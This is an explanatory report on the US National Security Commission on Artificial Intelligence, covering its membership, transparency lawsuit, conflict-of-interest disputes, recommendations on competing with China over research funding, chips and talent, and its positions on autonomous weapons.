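# The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Its 2021 Final Report

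## How the Commission was created, how it worked and whose interests it represented

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary US government body that advised Congress and the President on artificial intelligence and national security. Congress created it in August 2018, and it closed on 1 October 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair, and Ylli Bajraktari led the staff as executive director. In its final report of 1 March 2021, the Commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an era of AI, and it proposed a long programme of spending, chip policy, recruitment and military adoption of AI.

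The United States had few laws specifically about AI in 2021, and the Commission had shaped a good share of them, according to Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021). Some of the people and companies involved remain close to government. Fortune (2025) described Schmidt as a big part of bringing Silicon Valley and Washington together. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight technology firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Executives from four of the eight (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) had served on the Commission, though that does not prove that its advice led to the agreements.

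### Section 1051

The Commission was created by Section 1051, a short part of a large defence law, the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018). Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set defence policy. The House passed this one by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 5515)* (2019). President Trump signed it on 13 August 2018.

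Section 1051 told the Commission to work out how the country could advance AI, machine learning and related technologies to meet its security and defence needs. The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the topics that the law prescribed:

- national competitiveness
- ways to keep a technological advantage
- trends in international cooperation and competition
- investment in basic and advanced research
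- workforce and training
- the potential risks of military use
- ethical concerns
- data standards and incentives to share data
- the future evolution of AI

Only two of the nine, military risk and ethics, are directly about harm. Congress had mainly asked how to get more and better AI, and any judgement of the Commission's leanings has to allow for that.

An NDAA authorizes a programme and can state how much the government may spend on it, but the money comes from a separate law, an appropriation. The Commission's own budget began as an authorization of $10 million for fiscal 2019, as Edwards (2018) reported in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*. Congress later took up many of the Commission's ideas through NDAAs, so a recommendation could become law and still have no funding.

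The Commission had little formal power. The law required it to carry out a review and report its findings and recommendations to the President and Congress. It could not issue rules or make binding decisions, and the federal judge who examined its status in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) found no sign that it could compel testimony or punish anyone for withholding it. Any influence it had came from persuasion and from its members' access to people in power.

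### The fifteen commissioners

The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one member apiece, for a total of twelve. The secretary of defense chose two more and the secretary of commerce one. The table follows the list that NSCAI published with its report.

| Commissioner | Position | Nominated through |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Schmidt Futures; former Google chief executive | House Armed Services (Republican) |
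| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | House Armed Services (Democrat) |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense | Senate Armed Services (Democrat) |
| Katharina McFarland | Former Pentagon acquisition official | Senate Armed Services (Republican) |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | House Intelligence (Republican) |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | House Intelligence (Democrat) |
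| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University | Senate Intelligence (Republican) |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Senate Intelligence (Democrat) |
| Andy Jassy | Head of Amazon Web Services | House Energy and Commerce (Republican) |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications commissioner | House Energy and Commerce (Democrat) |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Senate Commerce (Republican) |
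| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce (Democrat) |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | Secretary of defense |
| Andrew Moore | Head of AI, Google Cloud | Secretary of defense |
| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Secretary of commerce |

Senator Mark Warner first nominated a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, for Darby's seat and then withdrew the nomination, Inside Defense reported. Darby ran In-Q-Tel, the venture fund Louie had founded, which invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies.

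Five of the fifteen commissioners came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, counting the chair, Schmidt, who sat on the board of Google's parent company until 2019. None came from a civil liberties organisation. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman overstated the companies' share when she told Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press that the members were basically current and former chief executives and senior managers of big technology companies.

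### From briefings to a final report

Commissioners kept their regular jobs and met in full session every other month and in working groups monthly. A staff of 26, according to the charter, did the daily work. Government departments lent civilian and military personnel, as Bajraktari acknowledged in NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*. By November 2019 the Commission had received more than 200 briefings, some classified.

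The Commission's original timetable was tight, with the first report due in May 2019 and the last in October 2020, according to a slide in papers that NSCAI (2020) later released. The Commission delivered its initial report in July 2019 and an interim report that November. Fraser-Reid summarises the interim report as a preliminary assessment of foreign threats, AI's uses in defence, economic competitiveness and ethics. In December 2019 Congress gave the Commission another year, which moved the final report to March 2021.

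The extra year changed how the Commission worked. From March 2020 it issued recommendations roughly every quarter, citing federal budget deadlines and the pace of AI development. VentureBeat (2020) reported that the July 2020 memo contained 35 proposals, ranging from an accredited university for government AI staff to faster adoption of AI at the Pentagon. A second interim report followed in October. Congress received these papers while it was working on the NDAA for fiscal 2021. By the Commission's own count, the version that passed that December, before the final report was published, included 19 of its recommendations.

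Commissioners approved the 756-page final report at a public meeting on 1 March 2021. The preface calls the report a consensus, though according to VentureBeat, Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on Chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest.

The report has two parts of eight chapters each. "Defending America in the AI Era" covers threats, warfare, intelligence, government staffing, the reliability of AI systems and civil liberties. "Winning the Technology Competition" covers rivalry with China, skilled workers, research, intellectual property, chips, technology protection, alliances and related technologies. The chapters give the main recommendations, and the Blueprints for Action set out the steps for each department. NSCAI's *The Final Report* lists a Blueprint for every chapter except Chapter 4, on autonomous weapons. The Commission also attached a funding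 table, draft executive orders and draft bills, so that a sympathetic congressional office could start from legal text that was already written.

The report's best-known target is a military that is "AI-ready" by 2025. Chapter 2 calls for the Department of Defense to have the foundations for widespread integration of AI in place by that year, but does not require AI to be in use throughout the armed forces by then. Chapter 3 warns that even a military with those foundations would be at a disadvantage without new concepts and ways of operating.

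### The transparency lawsuit

The Commission admitted no members of the public to its first sixteen months of meetings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties research group, challenged this under two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to release existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and publish their papers even if no one requests them.

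In September 2019 EPIC asked the Commission for its records, advance notice of its meetings and access to them. The Commission acknowledged the letter but did not otherwise respond. Two weeks later, on 27 September, EPIC (2019) sued. Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington first denied EPIC an immediate order on the records, because EPIC had not shown that delay would cause irreparable harm.

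EPIC first won in December 2019, when McFadden rejected the government's argument that the Commission was not an "agency" under FOIA. He compared the founding statute with FOIA's definition and wrote that "Congress could have hardly been clearer" (Levine, 2020, *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). The Commission began releasing past records in January 2020.

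After that defeat, the government argued that if the Commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument on 1 June 2020. Congress had widened FOIA's definition of an agency in 1974 to include bodies without substantial independent authority, and the Commission was an agency only in that wider sense. Such a body could also be an advisory committee. Congress had set up the Commission to make recommendations to the President, which is close to FACA's definition of an advisory committee. The same 2018 law also exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FACA by name, but not the AI commission.

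FACA does not cover committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and the government's remaining argument was that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees. McFadden rejected this because they served a temporary body at irregular intervals, which made them neither permanent nor part-time. The court held that the Commission had to give timely notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

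The Commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, and by then it had handed over thousands of pages, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). These included a guide to good practice for advisory commissions, which the Commission had received in early 2019. EPIC (2020) pointed out that the guide contained no recommendations on transparency or public participation. EPIC and the Commission settled in July 2021.

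The Commission gives a more favourable account in the preface, where it describes itself as "committed to transparency" and cites five public plenary sessions lasting about 15 hours in all, more than two dozen FOIA requests answered, over 2,500 pages released and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. The preface does not mention the lawsuit, in which the Commission had resisted both laws. All five sessions came after the June 2020 ruling. The Commission was open in the last eight months before the final report, when outsiders could read and criticise drafts, but it had settled its March 2020 recommendations before any member of the public had watched it deliberate.

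### The conflict-of-interest dispute

The secrecy troubled critics more because several commissioners stood to gain from the Commission's advice. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for Pentagon cloud computing contracts, one of which, known as JEDI, was worth $10 billion. The Commission recommended that the Pentagon build an internal AI platform using computing and storage from a pool of vetted cloud companies. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Wired that the Commission was "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". The dispute went back partly to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Whittaker had helped to organise protests against it inside Google. Google left the project in 2018, and O'Brien reported that Schmidt told senators he disagreed with the decision.

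The most specific charges concern Schmidt's investments, and Senator Elizabeth Warren collected them in a letter to the secretary of defense, drawing on reporting by CNBC and Protocol. According to Warren (2022), Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into companies focused on AI, while the Commission urged the government to raise its AI research spending to $32 billion a year by 2026. Schmidt's venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. It had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while Schmidt chaired the Commission. Schmidt also had a personal stake in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had disclosed this stake to the government, but the public learned of it only in 2022.

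The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported that Schmidt pursued personal and business ties with China's AI industry while warning policymakers about it, and that he travelled to China two weeks after the Commission's interim report of November 2019.

The commissioners were subject to ethics rules. According to Warren, the Pentagon treats members of its advisory committees as special government employees, who file a financial report and sign a statement disqualifying them from particular matters that affect the interests listed in it. Criminal law also forbids them to take part "personally and substantially" in any particular matter that affects their finances, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Awarding a contract to Rebellion Defense would be a particular matter, but advice that the whole government should spend more on AI is much harder to classify as one, even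 though it could enrich an AI investor. The abstentions by Moore and Horvitz show that commissioners saw the problem, since Chapter 2 covers the Pentagon's technical foundations and Chapter 11 covers research money. VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Jassy or Catz, whose companies also sell cloud services.

Schmidt's spokesperson told Wired that he was appointed for his expertise in technology and had filed the required ethics paperwork, which Pentagon lawyers reviewed. Bajraktari replied that most of the fifteen commissioners were not from the technology industry, that lawmakers and agencies had chosen them, and that the Commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as allied governments. Horvitz said he had found every commissioner deeply committed to the mission, whatever their affiliation. Amazon pointed to Jassy's public remarks on urgency, and Oracle did not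 respond. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, praised the Commission's work as a concrete, strategic plan for US technology policy.

These replies make a fair case that the members followed the procedure, but they do not settle whether the procedure was strong enough. Outsiders had little means of judging. *Playing Both Sides*, by EPIC's lawyer Ben Winters (2022), reports that the lawsuit produced commissioners' ethics forms with the details redacted, and that Schmidt's 38-page disclosure was withheld in full. None of the charges is evidence that Schmidt broke the law or that an investment changed a recommendation. Winters's broader criticism is that the Commission pressed for adoption and proposed few binding protections for individuals. That criticism does not depend on the commissioners' investments, because Section 1051 had already steered the Commission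 in that direction.

Warren proposed that agencies publish ethics and recusal information for every advisory committee member. More disclosure was already required in other settings. For a House hearing in May 2023, Schmidt (2023) completed a public form that listed Rebellion Defense, Civis Analytics and SandboxAQ among the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser.

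## Competing with China: research money, chips and skilled people

The second half of the final report is based on the Commission's judgement that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years, and that American companies would not prevent this without more government help. The Commission asked for research money, support and protection for the chip industry, and measures to train or attract skilled people. By late 2026 it had most of what it wanted for chip manufacturing, but little on research money or immigration.

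### The argument about China

*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, Chapter 9 of NSCAI's final report, describes China as an already strong rival. Chinese firms had made leading advances in language processing and facial recognition, Chinese researchers published respected papers, and the government guided ministries, universities and companies with AI plans. The Commission wrote that none of this would matter for national security if China's government were not authoritarian and a threat to American interests. It also accused the Chinese state of acquiring foreign technology by legal and illegal means. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* cites an estimate that Chinese technology theft cost the United States $300 billion to $600 billion a year.

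The Commission judged that the United States still led in AI but that its lead was shrinking. The main indexes generally put the United States ahead, but the Commission thought China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it in the coming decade. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work put it more strongly, calling China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications.

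Markets alone were unlikely to preserve the US lead in AI. Federal spending on research of all kinds had fallen from above 2% of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7% in 2018, and industry was drawing professors and graduate students out of universities. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs. The most advanced chips now came from abroad. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives an economic reason as well. Firms do less early research than would be best for society because its benefits spread well beyond the firm that pays for it.

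The Commission proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president, to write a national technology strategy, but denied that it wanted a state-directed economy. It recommended "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors rather than cutting China off. It also recommended a regular high-level dialogue in which the two countries could raise concerns about AI and look for joint work on problems such as climate change.

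### Research money

The Commission wanted Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Starting from $2 billion in 2022, spending would total $62 billion over five years. The detailed plan, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), starts instead from $1 billion in fiscal 2020, but doubling every year from there would have produced $64 billion in 2026, twice the target. According to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*, $32 billion a year would have brought federal spending on AI research close to that on biomedical research.

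The table shows the target beside official totals. The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing and networking. The 2026 total comes from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Federal AI research | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.12 billion | Actual |
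| 2024 | $8 billion | $2.98 billion | Enacted |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.32 billion | President's request |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion | President's request |

In 2023 government funding was still more than three quarters of the Commission's target. It then stayed roughly flat while the target kept doubling, and the 2026 request was less than a tenth of the target. The official totals are also generous, because they include some Pentagon offices and projects in which AI is a secondary concern, such as some robotics research. Research mainly about AI came to $1.91 billion in 2023 and $1.83 billion in the 2026 request.

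Final spending for 2026 may well be higher than the request, because Congress rejected the deepest cuts. The president asked for $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of AI research, and Congress gave it $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. But even NSF's entire budget for all fields of science would cover only about a quarter of the Commission's $32 billion. The administration has since pledged $5 billion for AI in science. That money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies while total federal research funding falls in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Much of it therefore looks like a transfer from other science.

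Schmidt and Work also asked for $40 billion "to expand and democratize federal AI R&D", without a breakdown. This is probably the combined annual level of defence and non-defence spending that the Commission hoped to reach. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the Commission wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, and adding that to the $32 billion for non-defence research gives $40 billion. The figure cannot be the five-year cost of the non-defence series, which is $62 billion.

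Much of the money would have gone through a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, with a budget of $20 billion a year by 2026. It was meant to turn scientific ideas into working technology in eight fields, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Congress did not create the agency, but in 2022 it passed a law that provided for a smaller technology directorate inside NSF. The Commission also asked for $200 million a year for three years to set up 30 more National AI Research Institutes, groups of universities working on a common theme. NITRD records $118.5 million for all the institutes in 2023 and $69 million in 2024.

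Private US investment in AI has grown greatly in the meantime, and CSIS puts it at more than $109 billion in 2024. CSIS argues that the Commission's target still matters, because companies mostly pay for late-stage research and products and have less reason to fund work on privacy, security or how AI models reach their answers. It concedes that the original target may no longer be feasible. Private investment has also done little to spread advanced research beyond a few large companies, which was the Commission's other aim.

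### Chips: subsidies at home

Each new generation of chip manufacturing packs smaller transistors into the same space. The Commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China and to have several domestic sources of the most advanced chips. The country had none at the time. Schmidt and Work noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of them. That plant is in Taiwan, so the manufacturing lead the Commission wanted to protect belonged largely to a partner of the United States.

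To bring production back to the United States, the Commission proposed a 40% refundable tax credit for chip plants and equipment. If the credit was larger than a company's tax bill, the government would pay the company the difference. The Commission also asked for $12 billion for microelectronics research. Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving chip manufacturing would cost the federal government perhaps $35 billion in total.

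Congress came close to enacting the Commission's recommendations for chips. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021 authorized chip subsidies two months before the final report but did not fund them. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing, $11 billion for research run by the Department of Commerce, and a 25% tax credit for projects that began construction before the end of 2026. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35% for facilities that enter service after 2025, five points short of the 40% the Commission had proposed. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, largely in exchange for grants under the CHIPS Act. This was more direct state involvement than the tax credits and research money the Commission had recommended.

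The Commission can claim only part of the credit, because the idea was already in law when it published its report and a shortage of car chips had made the problem obvious.

### Chips: export controls

The Commission was cautious about export controls. It thought controls on AI algorithms would fail because the algorithms were so widely available, and it warned that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips would damage US industry. It preferred to restrict a few machines that only the United States and its allies could make. The most important were lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. Argon fluoride immersion machines, an older type, send light of a longer wavelength through a film of water and can still make advanced chips.

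NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021), the Blueprint for Chapter 14, asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse almost all licences to export either type to China. For finished AI chips, it proposed only a ban on their use for mass surveillance and a requirement to report sales to China.

The first Trump administration had already been working with the Dutch government from 2019 to keep EUV machines out of China, as CNAS (2025) recounts. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went much further on finished chips than the Commission had proposed. It barred sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and extended the rules to foreign products made with American technology, as Wilse-Samson explains in *High Technology Competition*.

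It did less on the older machines than the Commission had asked. Chinese chipmakers still buy immersion machines and adapt them to make advanced chips, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Ball (2025) told a House hearing that the main weakness was Washington's failure to align its allies' rules with its own. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, likewise found that countrywide controls had kept only the most advanced equipment out of China. The Commission had identified both the machines and the need for a common policy in 2021.

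Policy on finished chips has swung back and forth since then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework to control the global spread of AI chips, and within days the new Trump administration ordered officials to find and close loopholes (Allen, 2025). The administration dropped the framework that May, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A year later the argument was mostly about enforcement. On 3 December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how many of its chips may have reached China in breach of the rules. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) discusses what remained unanswered. Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China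 can exploit, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*. The Commission had warned that the Commerce Department lacked the technical staff to design and enforce such rules.

Schmidt now seems to doubt that the controls have worked. *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in June 2026, reports on a video in which he said that he and others had worked hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to help but was starting to fail. He said that Chinese developers had built top models on weaker hardware, and that China was now less than six months behind, when a year earlier he had thought the gap was one to two years. The date of these remarks is uncertain. The site placed them in May 2026, at the second AI expo of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank that Schmidt founded to continue the Commission's work, but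 SCSP held its second expo in June 2025, so they may be a year older.

AEI draws a more favourable conclusion from different evidence. It argues that the loss of EUV machines has held Huawei's output to a fraction of the US-led industry's, leaving Chinese AI companies without enough computing power to serve customers around the world. Both accounts can be right, because a company may have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to run it for hundreds of millions of people.

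It is harder to say whether the controls produced the two-generation lead. In 2024 an industry analyst quoted in ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) said that Chinese chipmakers were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. The Commission's target was being met, but the gap was much the same before the controls began. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that the controls help China in the long run by pushing Chinese firms towards domestic suppliers, and he points to a $47 billion state chip fund launched in May 2024. However, China was pursuing self-sufficiency before October 2022, so the controls can explain only part of that effort. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues much as the Commission did that controls can delay China but a lasting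 lead depends on investment at home.

### Skilled people

The Commission considered the shortage of technical staff a bigger obstacle for the government than any shortage of technology. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* argued that the best people stayed away more because they expected poor tools and little meaningful work than because of low pay. The Commission's boldest remedy was a Digital Service Academy, an accredited university modelled on the five military academies, whose graduates would become civilian government employees. It also proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year.

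Congress has created neither the academy nor the reserve. GAO, the congressional audit office, held a round table on the academy in October 2021. The closest equivalent to the civilian reserve the Commission wanted is a small Army Reserve unit that commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers in June 2025.

President Trump froze federal civilian hiring in January 2025, and in March his administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who built digital services for federal agencies. But in December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. These temporary posts fall well short of the permanent career path that the Commission had in mind.

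For the wider economy, the Commission wanted a second National Defense Education Act. The original, passed in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, paid for student loans and fellowships. NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* proposes 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), at a cost of $7.2 billion over five years. Congress never passed such an act. Brookie, Felt and colleagues' *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), from a later commission at the Atlantic Council, still devotes a chapter to building talent.

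The immigration proposals were more radical. The Commission wanted to offer a green card (permanent residence) to every foreigner who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, had a job offer in the field and passed a security check. The plan covered all of STEM, though people often describe it as a plan for AI graduates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited an estimate that it would have produced about 10,000 green cards a year. The Commission also wanted to double the annual number of employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000, and to create new visas for entrepreneurs and for specialists in emerging technologies.

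These plans included Chinese students. Some lawmakers wanted to bar them from STEM courses, but the Commission replied that 85% to 90% of China's top doctoral students stayed in the United States after graduating, and that admitting them deprived China of talent it needed. The Commission favoured extra checks on applicants with ties to foreign military or intelligence institutions.

The executive branch carried out some of the proposals that did not need Congress. The Biden administration revived an existing programme for foreign entrepreneurs in 2021, and in 2022 it clarified how STEM specialists could qualify for the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability. The proposals that needed Congress failed. The House passed a green card exemption for immigrants with STEM doctorates in February 2022, but negotiators removed it from the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act, which funded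 chip factories where those immigrants might have worked.

Since 2025, policy has mostly moved in the opposite direction. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, though President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The fee in particular conflicts with the Commission's belief that the United States gains more from skilled immigrants than any rival does.

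### Is it a race?

The Commission wrote repeatedly about winning, but its measurable targets concern funding, scholarships, visas and chip generations, and none of them defines a point at which the United States would have won.

Critics doubt that there is a single contest to win. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese companies put adoption first, at home and abroad, and that many release their models openly for others to use and modify. A country could build the best model and still see most of the world use someone else's. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* examines the competition one layer of technology at a time and warns against fixating on whatever gives the United States its lead today. This criticism partly applies to the Commission, whose programme for competing with China concentrated on research, chips and experts. The Commission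 did call for a coalition of democracies to promote their technology abroad, but it set no target for that work as concrete as its $32 billion for research or its two-generation lead in chips.

The Commission wrote in its executive summary that the race for AI was "not like the space race to the moon", and it treated AI as one of several linked technologies. It still believed that being first mattered, because advances in AI "build on themselves". If Schmidt is right that China is less than six months behind, five years of competition have not yet given the United States that kind of growing lead, though they still might. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, as central to the current debate over export controls. If that process becomes fast enough, a lead of a few months could matter far more than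 it did in 2021.

The Commission's best answer to its critics is that some of its proposals make sense even if there is no AI race. Relying on one plant near China for advanced chips is dangerous whichever country has the better AI, and a country benefits from keeping the scientists it has trained. This defence is weaker for the plan to double research spending every year, because a more gradual increase would also have strengthened American science. Only the belief that time was short could justify a sixteenfold rise in four years.

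## Autonomous weapons, testing and limits on the use of AI

The Commission wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Its plan for fast adoption raised an older argument about autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Commission concluded that the United States could lawfully use such weapons under its existing rules and should not support a global ban. It also proposed measures on nuclear weapons, crisis talks, testing and civil liberties. The government has adopted several of these, mostly as pledges or policies that a later president can withdraw.

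### The four judgments

Chapter 4 of the final report, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, makes four judgments:

- Well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, provided a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
- Existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that the United States fields safe and reliable systems and uses them lawfully.
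- There is little evidence that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
- The Commission does not support a global ban.

The legal argument is based on two duties. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Commission thought AI could help with the first duty. It cited a study of the Afghanistan war in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents where US forces harmed civilians. It left weighing civilian harm against military advantage to a human commander.

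Under the Commission's approach, a person authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, and the weapon may carry out later steps automatically. The number of automatic steps depends on how predictable the weapon is, how serious the threat is and how much time there is to act. A weapon that operates for a long period in a city may need fresh authorization more often than a similar weapon underwater or in space, where conditions are more predictable and there are fewer people. Where necessary, designers should build in points at which the weapon cannot continue until a person has checked its status. The Commission rejected a rule that a human must approve every step because it thought this was unrealistic and might lead commanders to use unguided weapons that would do more damage.

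Critics doubt that this kind of authorization gives a commander enough control. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* points out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly where or when the weapon will strike, or whom it will kill. Machine learning makes this worse, because even the developers may be unable to explain how the weapon recognizes a target. A commander who authorizes an attack on a group of targets is approving a description, which the weapon may apply much later, in conditions the commander did not foresee.

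The Commission's account of responsibility is weakest when a weapon does something its commander did not intend. In a footnote, the Commission says the commander is clearly accountable when a well-designed weapon correctly carries out the commander's intent. For unintended actions, it relies on states to test their weapons properly and set up rigorous procedures.

The Commission's evidence about Russia and China was also limited. Russia had used ground robots in Syria that performed poorly, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising a drone that could carry out lethal strikes autonomously. Neither government had published anything like the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so the Commission could not tell whether they had no safeguards or had kept them secret.

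### The arguments about a ban

The Commission had already opposed a ban in the draft it discussed publicly in January 2021, which JURIST's *US commission recommends against banning AI military weapons* (2021) covered. The final report gives three reasons for opposing a ban.

States had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so it was unclear what a ban would cover. The Commission feared that no definition could be clear enough while also exempting existing American weapons, some of which have had autonomous functions for decades. Critics reply that the core of a definition already exists. According to Just Security, the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, both understand autonomous weapons as those that select and strike targets without human intervention.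 The Pentagon also needs a working definition to decide which weapons require special approval. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which weapons states are willing to give up, and a clearer definition will not resolve it.

Verification is a more serious problem, because two drones can look identical even if only one needs a person's permission to fire. The difference is in the software. The Commission argued that inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and that states would refuse because this would expose their weapons' secrets.

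Just Security argues that international limits would build confidence in a shared reading of the law and help manage the risk of escalation. The Commission itself accepted that an unverifiable promise can be useful, since it asked Russia and China for a pledge on nuclear weapons. But every nuclear power has its own reasons to fear an accidental launch, whereas a country that secretly kept autonomous drones might gain an advantage in battle. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

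The Commission's other objection was that a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey the law. It expected any Russian or Chinese commitment to be empty. It also worried that American and allied forces might find it harder to fight together if the allies joined a ban and the United States did not, but noted that no ally with a US mutual defence agreement had yet supported one.

Just Security replies that national policies alone are unlikely to solve these problems. The Commission had itself warned that rivals might interpret the law differently, which is a reason to agree on common rules. Three research and advocacy groups, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, also argued that restraint was in America's own interest. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated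 Technologies* (2020), they warned that autonomous weapons could spread to non-state groups, or set off a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can react. They wanted the State Department to study the effects of possible international rules, including a ban. These dangers are real whether or not Russia and China can be trusted, but a ban that both countries ignored would do little to reduce them.

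The Commission said its position did not rule out other ways to reduce strategic risks, or future rules for specific types of weapon if states could verify compliance. The ICRC has proposed strict limits on the types of autonomous weapon and the situations in which forces use them, with humans able to supervise, intervene and switch them off. Just Security also suggests excluding autonomous weapons that target people directly. This rule could still allow systems that shoot down incoming missiles, which would answer part of the Commission's worry about definitions, but compliance would still be hard to verify.

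Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) offered recommendations on complying with the law and protecting civilians to the June 2026 UN talks on military AI in Geneva.

### The five recommendations for reducing risk

The Commission accepted that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by accident. They might malfunction, misread a signal, or interact with enemy systems in untested ways, and the speed of events would leave people little time to de-escalate. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reports that arms-control experts had raised these dangers with the Commission's representatives in November 2020. The experts asked for human control of nuclear decisions, automatic "tripwires" to stop machines from escalating without human approval, and talks with Russia and China. All three ideas appear in Chapter 4.

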